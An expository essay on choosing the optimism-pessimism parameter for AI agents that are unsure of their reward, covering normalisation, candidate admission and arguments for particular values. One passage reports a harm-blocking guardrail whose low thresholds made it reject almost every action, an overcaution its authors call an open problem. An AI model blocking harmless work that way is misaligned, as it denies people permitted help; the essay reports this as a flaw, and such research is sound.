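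The zero points matter at least as much as the units. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward function a designer writes down as mere evidence about the one the designer wants, and its robot plans for the worst case over a sample of candidates. Its appendix describes what happens if the features of one of two actions become the zero point, so that this action is worth 0 under every candidate. The robot will then always choose that action unless the other one is better under every single candidate. In the running example, subtracting one policy's values from all the others gives these results:

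| Policy set to zero | Bold scores highest | Moderate scores highest | Hold back scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| Moderate | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | never |
| Bold | above 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | below 0.25 |

With Bold as the reference policy, the most pessimistic agents choose Bold and the most optimistic choose Hold back. The reference policy is worth zero under every candidate, so it has no bad case and a pessimistic agent falls back on it. The designer's choice of reference is therefore a safety decision.

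*Inverse Reward Design* compares three reference points. Setting the initial state to zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure about the reward. Setting the typical outcome of training to zero makes it fall back on what it did in training. This worked best in a small comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The third option measures each path against all the other available paths under the same candidate reward function.

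Economists face the same choice when they estimate rewards from behaviour. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some of their conventions, such as giving one fixed action a reward of zero, making the rewards in each state sum to zero, or using data on outcomes to fix the average reward of the observed behaviour. It notes that these conventions are often substantive assumptions.

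### Putting candidates on one scale

Moral philosophers have debated a version of the unit problem. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might maximise expected choice-worthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for an option, averaged over the theories. This requires comparing the stakes under different theories, and several philosophers think such comparisons are rarely or never possible. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord study methods that impose a common scale by equalising some statistic across theories.

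Range normalisation equalises the gap between a theory's best and worst options, and variance normalisation equalises the spread of all its options. A designer of an AI agent could also use the value of the optimal policy, either rescaling each candidate so that its best policy is worth 100 or shifting it so that its best policy is worth 0. Applied to the three policies in the running example, with the zero points fixed as the table shows, the methods give these results:

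| Scale | Bold scores highest | Moderate scores highest | Hold back scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| Range: worst 0, best 100 | below 0.33 (tied with Hold back) | above 0.33 | below 0.33 (tied with Bold) |
| Variance: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | below 0.38 | above 0.38 | never |
| Best policy rescaled to 100 | never (ties at 0) | above 0.36 | below 0.36 |
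| Best policy shifted to 0 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | never (ties at 0) |

Every normalisation makes Moderate the cautious choice instead of Hold back, because each one compares a policy with the alternatives under the same candidate, and Hold back is the worst of the three under Candidates 1 and 2. Its guaranteed 40 was attractive only on the original scale. Shifting the best policy's value under each candidate to zero also turns maximin into minimax regret, because a policy's values then measure how far it falls short of the best available.

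A drawback of these methods is that they make a policy's Hurwicz score depend on the other available policies as well as on its own values. With range normalisation and an alpha of 0.6, Moderate scores 60 and Bold 40. If Hold back is unavailable, Moderate and Bold tie at every alpha. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method of this kind, applied separately to each decision, can produce cycles, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They recommend normalising once, over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by its prior probability of facing them. This also allows some decisions to have higher stakes under one theory than under another, but they admit that it is much harder to do in practice.

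Their test for a good method is "equal say": theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. Range normalisation fails it badly. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a view that forbids lying absolutely. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the absolutist view as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The Hurwicz rule makes this worse because it ignores credences, so Sophie's low credence in the absolutist view doesn't reduce its influence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the utilitarian view puts lying and telling the truth very close to 50, while the absolutist view puts lying at 0 and telling the truth at 100, so telling the truth wins at every alpha.

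Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation and give two formal arguments for it. The first treats a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option, and measures the theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference. Ordinary distance leads to variance normalisation, though other measures of distance lead to range normalisation or to normalisation by the average deviation from the median. The second concerns how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence would improve decisions by that theory's own standard. Equalising this improvement across theories also leads to variance normalisation.

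Neither argument was designed for the Hurwicz rule. Both settle only the units and leave the zero point free, because it makes no difference to an average. Variance normalisation can also depend on how the menu lists the policies. Adding a second copy of Hold back would raise the threshold between Bold and Moderate from 0.38 to 0.40, but would not affect range normalisation.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong prefers to take as the unit the gap between a reward function's optimal policy and a random policy, which gives each candidate an equal chance to improve on randomness. He concedes that "random policy" isn't well defined.

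A critic of giving candidates equal say could reply that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, so if a theory treats a decision as unimportant, the agent should represent it that way. This seems right when there is a fact about the stakes, but there is no such fact for a candidate recovered purely from behaviour.

Numerical labels, by contrast, supply both a unit and a zero, because candidates that match the same labels give the same rewards in familiar situations. But matching candidates where they agree can give one of them all the influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of average and total utilitarianism. If the two are matched on worlds with one person, total utilitarianism dominates almost every real decision, because billions of people are at stake. If they are matched on worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism dominates instead. Similarly,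 once Armstrong's agent can produce videos easily, the video goal could give far larger rewards than the other goal can.

Developers already normalise the reward models used to train language models from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes scale normalisation as common practice, since multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c². *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes two reward functions identical if they differ only in unit and zero. This is variance normalisation with the zero at the average. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current training methods estimate the mean and variance from sampled data, which ties the reward scale to that data. A pessimistic agent on such a scale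 would be cautious relative to the model's typical responses, and its zero would move as those responses changed. Developers could instead fix the scale with a known reference action, such as the response "I don't know", which plays much the same role as Hold back.

### Caution through admission

A designer can also make an agent cautious by admitting more candidates. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent whose candidates are world-models that predict its observations and rewards. The agent admits the models in order of probability, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among the admitted models. Alpha is always 1, and β sets the degree of pessimism. Every model predicts the same reward signal, bounded between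 0 and 1, so the rewards are already on the same scale.

Suppose an agent applied this rule to the running example with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in Candidates 1, 2 and 3. If β is below 0.9, the agent leaves out Candidate 3 and chooses Bold. If β is 0.9 or more, it admits all three and chooses Hold back. With a short list of candidates, changing β gives only coarse control over the agent's choice. The agent never chooses Moderate, because Moderate doesn't have the highest worst-case value for any subset of the candidates. Under the Hurwicz rule, it chooses Moderate for any alpha between 0.5 and 0.75.

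*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule in a guardrail that blocks actions likely to cause harm. The guardrail admits a theory if its probability is at least a certain fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. The paper calls this minimum fraction α, but it is unrelated to the weight on the worst case, so "admission threshold" is a clearer name. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the theories' fractions are 1, 1/3 and 1/10, so a threshold of 0.2 admits two theories and a threshold of 0.05 admits all three. The guardrail blocks an action if any admitted theory gives it too high a probability of harm, and these probabilities are also on a common scale.

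Their rule guarantees that if the threshold is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the admitted set forever, even if the agent's behaviour changes the data it sees. A low prior therefore requires a very low threshold, below 0.0005 for a prior of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05. Low thresholds also admit many wrong theories, and in a simple test such thresholds made the guardrail reject almost every action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some theories that fit even a very large dataset might treat harmless actions as harmful.

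Candidates that fit the evidence equally well are the hardest case for both rules, because evidence never changes their relative probabilities. Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories, one in which the harm variable tracks whether harm has happened and one in which it tracks whether harm has been recorded. The ratio between their probabilities stays at its prior value as long as the recording works. If the recording ever fails, the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the threshold low enough to admit both theories and the agent to treat tampering with the recording as a harm. In cases like this, β and the admission threshold only apply a cut-off to the designer's prior.

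An agent may have no single prior to truncate, only a set of credences that the evidence allows. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004), in *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information*, treat this set as given and let the agent select a smaller set inside it and apply maximin to that. In their example of global warming, applying maximin to all the credences that the science allows would dictate a single policy, leaving no room for societies to differ in their caution.

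Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, give axioms under which the agent shrinks the given set towards its centre by a fixed proportion. A policy's score is then

ε × (lowest expected value over the given set) + (1 − ε) × (expected value at the centre),

where ε is between 0 and 1. The agent maximises expected value when ε is 0 and applies maximin to the whole set when ε is 1. The centre is the Steiner point, which one finds by drawing a direction at random, moving to the furthest point of the set in that direction, and averaging the results over all directions.

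If the evidence allows every credence over the three candidates, the centre gives each of them one third, and the rule is the neo-additive one with alpha at 1 and ε in place of δ. Bold then wins when ε is below 0.1, Moderate between 0.1 and 0.5, and Hold back above 0.5. If the agent then learns only that Candidate 2 is at least as likely as Candidate 3, the centre moves to (10/24, 11/24, 3/24), and the lowest expected values become 30 for Bold and 40 for both Moderate and Hold back. Bold now wins up to an ε of about 0.57, and Moderate above that. For any ε above 0.1, the evidence therefore changes the agent's choice without changing ε, its attitude to imprecision.

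Gajdos and colleagues contrast this with an alpha-maxmin agent, which can't imitate an expected-value maximiser on sets of different sizes. A bet that pays 1 under one candidate and nothing under the others scores 1 − alpha however many candidates there are. With equal credences, its expected value is 1/2 for two candidates and 1/3 for three, so no single alpha matches both. This counts in favour of contraction if the candidates are distinct readings. If some are copies, contraction is sensitive to them in a way the Hurwicz rule is not, because the centre depends on how many candidates the list contains.

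*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a comparable method for language-model training. The method takes the worst-case reward over a region around the best-fitting reward model, and the size of that region serves the same purpose as β.

Admission gets harder when the sources of evidence conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Her stated preference suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her purchases suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. One of the paper's criteria also admits every mixture of the two, including (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), in case only some of the weights are wrong.

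A Hurwicz agent that admitted all four would choose the $2 flight at every alpha, because it has both the highest worst value (−63) and the highest best value (−7). But every flight's worst value comes from (−9, −9) and its best from (−1, −1), which express the same preference in different units. Alice's actual conflict between money and time has no effect on the result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent maximises expected reward and can ask Alice. The example shows why a designer who uses the Hurwicz rule should settle the scale before deciding which candidates to admit.

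### Extreme candidates

Alpha and admission protect an agent from extreme candidates in different ways. Suppose Candidate 4 assigns 1,000 to Bold and 40 to each of the other two policies. At an alpha of 0.9, where Hold back previously won, Bold now scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and wins easily. Conversely, Candidate 5 assigns 40 to Hold back and −1,000 to each of the other two policies.

| Candidates on the list | Bold scores highest | Moderate scores highest | Hold back scores highest |
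|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 1 to 3 and 4 | below 0.96 | never | above 0.96 |
| 1 to 3 and 5 | below 0.05 | never | above 0.05 |
| All five | below 0.48 | never | above 0.48 |

Maximin ignores Candidate 4, but Candidate 5 is enough to make it reject everything except Hold back. *Inverse Reward Design* notes the same limitation in its worst-case robot, which avoids unfamiliar lava but would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. An agent with an intermediate alpha is exposed to both kinds of extreme, because alpha only scales extreme values down, and a large enough value can still decide the choice. Admission depends on a candidate's probability, not on the size of the rewards it assigns. If Candidates 4 and 5 each have a credence of 0.001, an agent with a β of 0.99 leaves out both, whatever values they assign.

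That protection may exclude the extreme candidate that keeps the agent safe. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result relies on a candidate much like Candidate 5. For any event that has never happened, they consider a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's past observations cannot be evidence against this model. If β is high enough to admit it, any policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets a mentor, such as a human, decide.

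They prove that the agent avoids causing the event with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the cautionary model. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. At that level the agent also admits a great many other far-fetched models, which is why the mentor matters so much. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often.

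A bounded scale limits the damage from extreme candidates but doesn't remove it. If the designer cuts off all values below 0 and above 100, Candidate 4 values Bold at 100 and has no effect, because Bold's best value was already 100. Candidate 5 then values Moderate and Bold at 0. Bold wins below an alpha of 0.6 and Hold back wins above it. The agent still never chooses Moderate, but at an alpha of 0.1 it no longer refuses every risk. A candidate can also distort the choice with a high value that is within the bounds. If one valued Moderate at 100, Moderate would win at every alpha from just above 0 to 0.86.

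Rescaling an extreme candidate to fit the bounds works much worse than cutting off its values. Range normalisation turns Candidate 4's values of 40, 40 and 1,000 into 0, 0 and 100, which lowers Hold back's worst value from 40 to 0. If the other candidates keep their original values, Bold wins at every alpha below 1, so the rescaled candidate does more harm than it did with its original value of 1,000.

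Bounds also stop helping the agent choose between policies as the list of candidates grows. Once every policy except Hold back is worth 0 under some candidate and 100 under another, they all score 100 × (1 − alpha), whatever their values under the other candidates. If Hold back is worth 40 under every candidate, the agent chooses it when alpha is above 0.6 and is indifferent among the others when alpha is below 0.6. Adding one candidate that values Hold back at 0 and another that values it at 100 makes every policy tie at every alpha.

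## Arguments for choosing a particular alpha

A designer who has put the candidate rewards on one scale and decided which ones to admit still has to choose alpha. To see what a value of alpha commits an agent to, suppose the agent can choose between an uncertain policy, with best value M and worst value m, and a policy worth s under every candidate. Under the Hurwicz rule it prefers the uncertain policy exactly when

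alpha < (M − s) / (M − m).

For Bold against Hold back, this break-even alpha is (100 − 40) / (100 − 0), or 0.6. For Moderate against Hold back, it is (70 − 40) / (70 − 30), or 0.75. The rule favors the uncertain option when its possible gain over the sure option, M − s, is more than alpha / (1 − alpha) times its possible loss, s − m.

| Alpha | Possible gain needed per point of possible loss |
|---|---|
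| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

An agent with an alpha of 0.9 won't risk losing 10 points unless it might gain more than 90. A designer who picks 0.9 should have some reason for requiring a gain-to-loss ratio of nine rather than, say, the ratio of four that an alpha of 0.8 requires.

An argument for a particular alpha has to justify an attitude to not knowing which candidate is right, because alpha can't be read simply as the probability that things go badly. Different policies go badly under different candidates, so no single set of credences explains the agent's choices. At an alpha of 0.7, Bold and a policy worth (0, 60, 100) both score 30, so the agent prefers Hold back, which scores 40, to either. Yet the two policies' values add up to at least 100 under every candidate, so at least one of them has an expected value of 50 or more, whatever the credences.

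### Copying the principal's attitude

Perhaps the most natural proposal is to give the agent the same attitude to ambiguity as its principal, the person it works for. This assumes that the agent should act as its principal would, that the principal's attitude to ambiguity is part of this, and that a test can measure that attitude. The test follows from the break-even formula. The principal considers a policy worth 100 under one reading of the goal and 0 under the other, and names the sure value s that they consider equally good. A principal who names 35 has an alpha of 0.65.

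Kreinovich's *Decision Making under Interval (and More General) Uncertainty* describes an efficient way to measure how much people value outcomes. The experimenter offers the midpoint of the range of possible values, keeps the half that must contain the person's answer, and repeats. Each reply halves the range, so the same method would determine alpha to within 0.01 in seven replies.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes proxy agents, which copy their user's risk attitude, from off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitude the developers set or tightly constrain. In the paper's example, Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, and Kate settles for the mediocre restaurant. An assistant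 that knew only their tastes and the odds could not serve them both. When the odds are also unknown, the assistant needs a value of alpha to choose.

Alpha is hard to measure reliably. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. The indifference test also recovers alpha only if the person considers both readings completely open, because choices alone can't separate alpha from the prior set. A person may also not have a single alpha. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) notes that the same person can avoid ambiguity in one problem and seek it in another, and offers a model in which the attitude depends on the credibility of the experts who disagree. Such a principal might respond differently to two candidates from trusted sources than to two from doubtful ones.

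Suppose the test works and the person's alpha for small bets is 0.55. Using 0.55 for irreversible choices that an agent makes on the person's behalf needs further justification. At any stakes, an agent with that alpha accepts a possible loss in return for a possible gain a little over 1.2 times as large. Someone might accept those terms for lunch money, knowing that they can bet again tomorrow, but refuse them for their house. If the values already reflect how much the house matters, the Hurwicz rule can't represent this difference with a single alpha. The test would have to use stakes close to those of the real choice, and nobody can run an experiment with real consequences at those stakes.

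Choosing an alpha is harder still because the agent acts on someone else's behalf. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment on how people choose for themselves and for others, compared two ways of measuring the difference. The "no-skin" method underestimated both the number of participants who were more risk averse for others than for themselves and the number whose attitudes were about the same. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose on those people's behalf. In some settings people were more cautious when choosing for others, and in some they were more daring.

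These findings describe what people do, but the argument is about what a proxy should do. Thoma thinks the answer depends on why the principal is cautious. Take a patient who must either lose 2 years of life for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the second treatment is 1.8 years, but a cautious patient might still prefer the first. Suppose a doctor picks the second and all goes well. If caution is only the patient's way of pursuing a longer life, the patient got everything they wanted. If the patient values security for its own sake, the doctor took away something they valued, even though the outcome was good. The case for copying the principal's caution is much stronger if the principal values security in itself. Otherwise a cautious person might reasonably want a more daring agent.

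The choice of alpha may also depend on who the principal is. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an artificial agent stands in for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once. Suppose a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Choosing the certain rescue seems reasonable for someone who faces the choice once. But a designer who makes a hundred such independent choices can expect the risky option to save 150 people instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that agents standing in for designers should be risk-neutral in each choice.

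That conclusion does not apply to uncertainty about the reward. The averaging works because the designer knows the odds and the cases are independent, but every copy of an agent may rely on the same list of candidates. If Candidate 3 is right, Bold is worth 0 every time. A hundred choices of Bold are then worth 10,000 in total at best and 0 at worst, while a hundred choices of Hold back are worth 4,000, so the break-even alpha is still 0.6.

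Not knowing whether the cases are related doesn't help the designer either. In *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, Urenda and Kreinovich applied the Hurwicz formula to two options under every possible relation between their gains, then applied it again to the range of results. The value was the same as if they had applied the formula to the sum of the two best cases and the sum of the two worst. A designer responsible for a million agents therefore has no special reason to choose a neutral alpha, and may have a reason to be more careful, since all the agents could be wrong together.

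### Symmetry and an alpha of one half

A designer with no principal whose pessimism the agent can copy might hope that some neutral principle fixes alpha. Kreinovich derives the Hurwicz rule with alpha left free, then gives an argument for setting it to one half.

The derivation concerns the price a person should pay for a gain that lies somewhere between m and M. The price must lie in that range, not fall when either end rises, and be additive, meaning that the price of two such gains together is the sum of their separate prices. Let c be the price of a gain between 0 and 1. Splitting that gain into n equal parts shows that a gain between 0 and 1/n costs c/n, so a gain between 0 and any r costs c × r. A gain between m and M is a guaranteed gain of m plus a gain between 0 and M − m, so it costs m + c × (M − m). This is the Hurwicz score with an alpha of 1 − c, but the three requirements do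 not determine c.

To fix it, Kreinovich considers an event about which the chooser knows nothing:

1. A bet that pays 100 if the event happens and a bet that pays 100 if it doesn't are equally good. Each is worth 100 × (1 − alpha).
2. Tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take is exactly as good as either bet, since the two are equally good.
3. The coin toss gives a 50% chance of 100 whether or not the event happens, so it is worth 50.

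Together these imply that alpha is one half.

A pessimist should reject step 2. The coin toss hedges one bet with the other and turns unknown odds into known ones, so someone who dislikes ambiguity has reason to prefer it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom allows this preference, so the argument assumes the ambiguity neutrality it is meant to prove. One could defend step 2 by pointing out that after the toss, the chooser holds one of the original bets and is no better off than before. But anyone who reasons this way gives up any benefit from hedging.

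With three candidates, step 2 also leads to a contradiction. The policies (100, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100) all score 100 × (1 − alpha). Choosing among them at random with equal chances gives an expected value of 33.3 under every candidate, so alpha would have to be two thirds. But (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100) also have equal scores, and a coin toss between them has an expected value of 50 under every candidate, so alpha would have to be one half. No alpha meets both requirements, so anyone who accepts step 2 in general should give up the Hurwicz rule rather than set alpha to one half.

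Kreinovich also points out an oddity that counts against an alpha of one half. Suppose a policy pays off with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and the payoff is worth between 0 and 100. With alpha at one half, an agent that applies the rule to each range separately gets a probability of 0.5 and a payoff of 50, for a value of 25. An agent that knows only the range of the product, from 0 to 80, gets 40, so the extra detail lowers the value by 15. In general, the gap is alpha × (1 − alpha) times the product of the two ranges' widths, so it is zero when alpha is 0 or 1 and largest when alpha is one half.

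Another argument for an alpha of one half is that the Hurwicz rule then sometimes agrees with minimax regret, which many people find attractive for its own sake. D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, studies how to decide who should get a treatment, such as job training, when the data give only upper and lower bounds on its effect. If the effect on a group lies between −20 and 60, treating the group risks a regret of 20 and not treating it risks a regret of 60, so minimax regret favours treatment. The Hurwicz rule at one half, applied to the effect of treatment, also favours it because the midpoint of the bounds is positive. D'Adamo shows that the two rules agree if the effect on each group can take any value within its bounds, whatever the effects on the other groups, and if the available policies include the one that treats exactly those groups whose midpoint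 is positive.

When the second condition fails, the rules can disagree. Suppose a planner must treat either both of two equally large groups or neither. Treatment would help the first group by 30 to 40 points, and its effect on the second lies between −80 and 20. The midpoints, 35 and −30, have a positive sum, so the Hurwicz rule at one half favours treating both. D'Adamo measures regret against the best conceivable assignment, even one that the planner can't choose. By that measure, the maximum regret is 80 for treating both and 40 + 20 = 60 for treating neither, so minimax regret favours treating neither.

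Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule at one half can also disagree when there are more than two options. In the running example, minimax regret selects Moderate from the three policies, while Moderate and Bold tie under the Hurwicz rule at one half. A designer who finds minimax regret convincing has a reason to use minimax regret itself, which is equivalent to an alpha of one half only in simple two-way choices.

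### Losses that nobody can reverse

Many people would instead set alpha high because an agent's mistakes may be permanent. If the agent holds back when Bold was the right choice, it can often act later, but if it chooses Bold and Candidate 3 turns out to be right, the damage may be irreparable.

The difficulty with raising alpha to guard against irreversible harm is that the candidates' values should already include that harm. Suppose that under Candidate 3, Bold also closes off later opportunities worth 60 points, which the table omits. Its worst value should then be −60 instead of 0, and the break-even alpha against Hold back drops from 0.6 to 60/160, or about 0.38. An agent with an alpha of 0.5 would now hold back if those were its only two options. Raising alpha above 0.6 instead of correcting the values would lead to the same choice here, but it would also make the agent refuse other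 policies with the same range of values whose bad results are easy to reverse. A designer who corrects the values and then raises alpha for the same reason counts the harm twice.

A more exact version of the argument has the same weakness. Suppose the agent must settle on a single estimate x of a policy's value, between m and M, and each point of overestimation is k times as bad as a point of underestimation. The worst-case loss is smallest when k × (x − m) = M − x. Solving for x gives the Hurwicz score with alpha = k / (k + 1), so if overestimates are three times as bad, alpha is 0.75. But when the agent uses the estimate to choose between the policy and a sure option, it can lose at most 10 points from an error of 10 points in either direction. Then k is 1 and alpha is one half, unless overestimates do harm that the values leave out.

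This objection doesn't apply to every kind of caution. In the rescue case, every life counts equally, so a preference for the certain rescue can't be explained by the second and third lives mattering less than the first. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion and considers it neither irrational nor immoral. If the odds of the risky rescue were completely unknown, the break-even alpha would be (3 − 1) / (3 − 0), or two thirds, and someone who preferred the certain rescue would have an alpha above that without double counting anything. This makes a high alpha permissible, but it gives no reason to think that a lower one would be a mistake.

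The best argument for a high alpha is probably that designers never manage to list every way a mistake could permanently close off future options, so a high alpha provides a safety margin for what they left out. But even an agent with an alpha of 1 will ignore the damage unless at least one candidate reward function gives the dangerous policy a low value. A high alpha can also mean giving up large potential benefits. When D'Adamo applied two versions of maximin to data from an American job-training programme, both recommended training nobody.

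### Tuning alpha on solved cases

A designer could also try to choose alpha empirically. This requires past problems in which several candidate reward functions fitted the evidence and someone later established which one was right. The designer runs the agent on these problems at many values of alpha and keeps the value that produced the most reward under the right functions.

If all the past problems looked like the running example, the best alpha depends on how often each candidate was right.

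| Share of cases in which Candidates 1, 2 and 3 were right | Hold back's average | Moderate's average | Bold's average | Best alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 40 | 55 | 65 | below 0.5 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40 | 45 | 40 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 15%, 15%, 70% | 40 | 39 | 24 | above 0.75 |

Tuning therefore yields a range of alphas that reflects how often pessimism helped in the past. This could work well for an agent that handles thousands of similar requests, each of which a person later checks. But an agent that can consult its designers needs alpha mainly when they can't tell it which candidate is right, and the collection of past cases includes only those in which somebody could. If a concept has no single correct extension, as with hot and cold, no case of it will ever enter the collection. The collection will also contain few rare disasters and few harms that take years to appear.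 A disaster that strikes once in 500 cases has about an 82% chance of being absent from a collection of 100. These gaps would mostly make the tuned alpha too low.

There is some evidence that good behaviour in simple cases is a poor guide to behaviour in harder ones. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues tested whether language models show the risk attitudes that people would expect of a given persona. The models made reasonable decisions in simplified settings but did worse in more complex ones. The experiment did not involve alpha, but a designer who tuned alpha on simple problems would similarly be assuming that good behaviour carries over to complex ones.

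### Whether any alpha will do

None of these arguments singles out one value of alpha, and one response is that none needs to. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, starts from William James's idea that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals, which people may weigh differently. Pettigrew represents these differences with the weights in the generalised Hurwicz criterion, which a person uses to choose their credences before they have any evidence. Different weights lead to different credences, many of which are rational. If the same is true of alpha, a designer can pick any value without making an error.

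Evidence might narrow the range. Pettigrew considers an urn with either one green ball and seven purple ones or the reverse. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and wants their credences about two draws to match the possible chances, faces eight possibilities. To reach those credences with the generalised criterion, they need to put at least 49/64 of the weight, about 77%, on the two best cases, which is extreme optimism. Milder optimism is enough for less lopsided urns. Pettigrew doesn't think a person's attitude to risk should have to depend on the contents of an urn, and so permits attitudes that don't lead to these credences.

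Permission of this kind isn't enough for an agent that acts for others. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two hikers are roped together in the mist. They value reaching the summit and avoiding injury equally, but the leader is very risk-inclined and the other very risk-averse. Pettigrew thinks it would be immoral for the leader to press on for both of them, even though both attitudes to risk are rational. The more cautious person should probably count for more, but not so much that one very timid person dictates every choice that affects a large population.

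The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise adopt the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes, which are a narrower group than the rational ones. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that Stefánsson has extended this rule to ambiguity. If the reasonable alphas ran from 0.5 to 0.8, the rule would select 0.8 and the agent would choose Hold back. Buchak argues that no reasonable person could fault the chooser for being too careful on their behalf. But if Candidate 1 is right, Hold back gives the person 60 fewer points than Bold, and it is not obvious why they should have no complaint. Hecht argues that taking a risk for someone can be permissible when it gives them their only chance of a minimally decent life.

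Buchak (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, connects the problem with distributing benefits and burdens across people. On her approach, a person's possible futures resemble different people, and concern for the worst off among them supports caution. But it isn't always clear which option is cautious. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* discusses the argument that Buchak's rule makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because a surviving humanity would face grave risks of its own, and raises objections to it. For an AI agent, the rule can be applied only after someone has decided which alphas are reasonable and put the candidates on a scale that makes the cautious policy look cautious.

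### Why not state a prior?

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by credences, could object to searching for the right alpha at all. Any good reason to choose an alpha of 0.7 over 0.3 must be a reason to take the worst case seriously, and so a reason to think it fairly likely. Someone with such a reason could instead assign a credence to each candidate reward function and maximise expected value. Schwarz makes a related objection to Pettigrew. If the evidence supports a particular probability for some claim, it is hard to see how any other credence could be rational. Pettigrew's approach therefore works only if the evidence supports no such probability.

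The objection is correct about some reasons for choosing alpha. Suppose a designer sets alpha to 0.7 because they think Candidate 3 is probably right, with credences of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 in Candidates 1, 2 and 3. The policy worth (0, 60, 100) has an expected value of 76 but scores only 30 at that alpha. A belief about a particular candidate belongs in the credences. Tuning is open to the same objection when the new problems have the same candidates as the old ones, because the designer could use the recorded frequencies directly. The objection is weaker when alpha comes from a principal's dislike of ambiguity or from the pure caution in the rescue case, since neither is a belief about which candidate is right.

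A defender of alpha can also argue that it requires less of a designer than a full prior, because alpha is one number and a prior over 100 candidates takes 99. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) gives a similar reason for modeling a central planner with alpha-maxmin, which is that the formula works directly on a set of probability distributions and needs no prior over them.

This count leaves out the numbers needed to set the scale of the rewards. With three candidates, the Hurwicz rule needs four numbers for the scale as well as alpha. Averaging needs only two in all, because only the product of each candidate's credence and its unit affects the choice. The Hurwicz rule therefore needs fewer numbers only if something else has already fixed the scale, such as numerical labels that all the candidates match. The generalised criterion lacks this advantage because it needs a weight for every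 rank.

A designer with no view on whether Candidate 1 or Candidate 3 is right may still be able to say how large a possible gain would justify a given possible loss. Alpha expresses that judgment, which can be rough. Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?*, consider a chooser who can give only a range for the parameter. In the running example, any range between 0.5 and 0.75 selects Moderate. But if the range is 0.5 to 0.7 and the only options are Bold and Hold back, Bold's score could be anything from 30 to 50, and Hold back's is 40. Applying the Hurwicz rule again to Bold's possible scores would settle the choice, but the designer would then have to justify a second weight.

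## Tests of adjustable pessimism in learning systems

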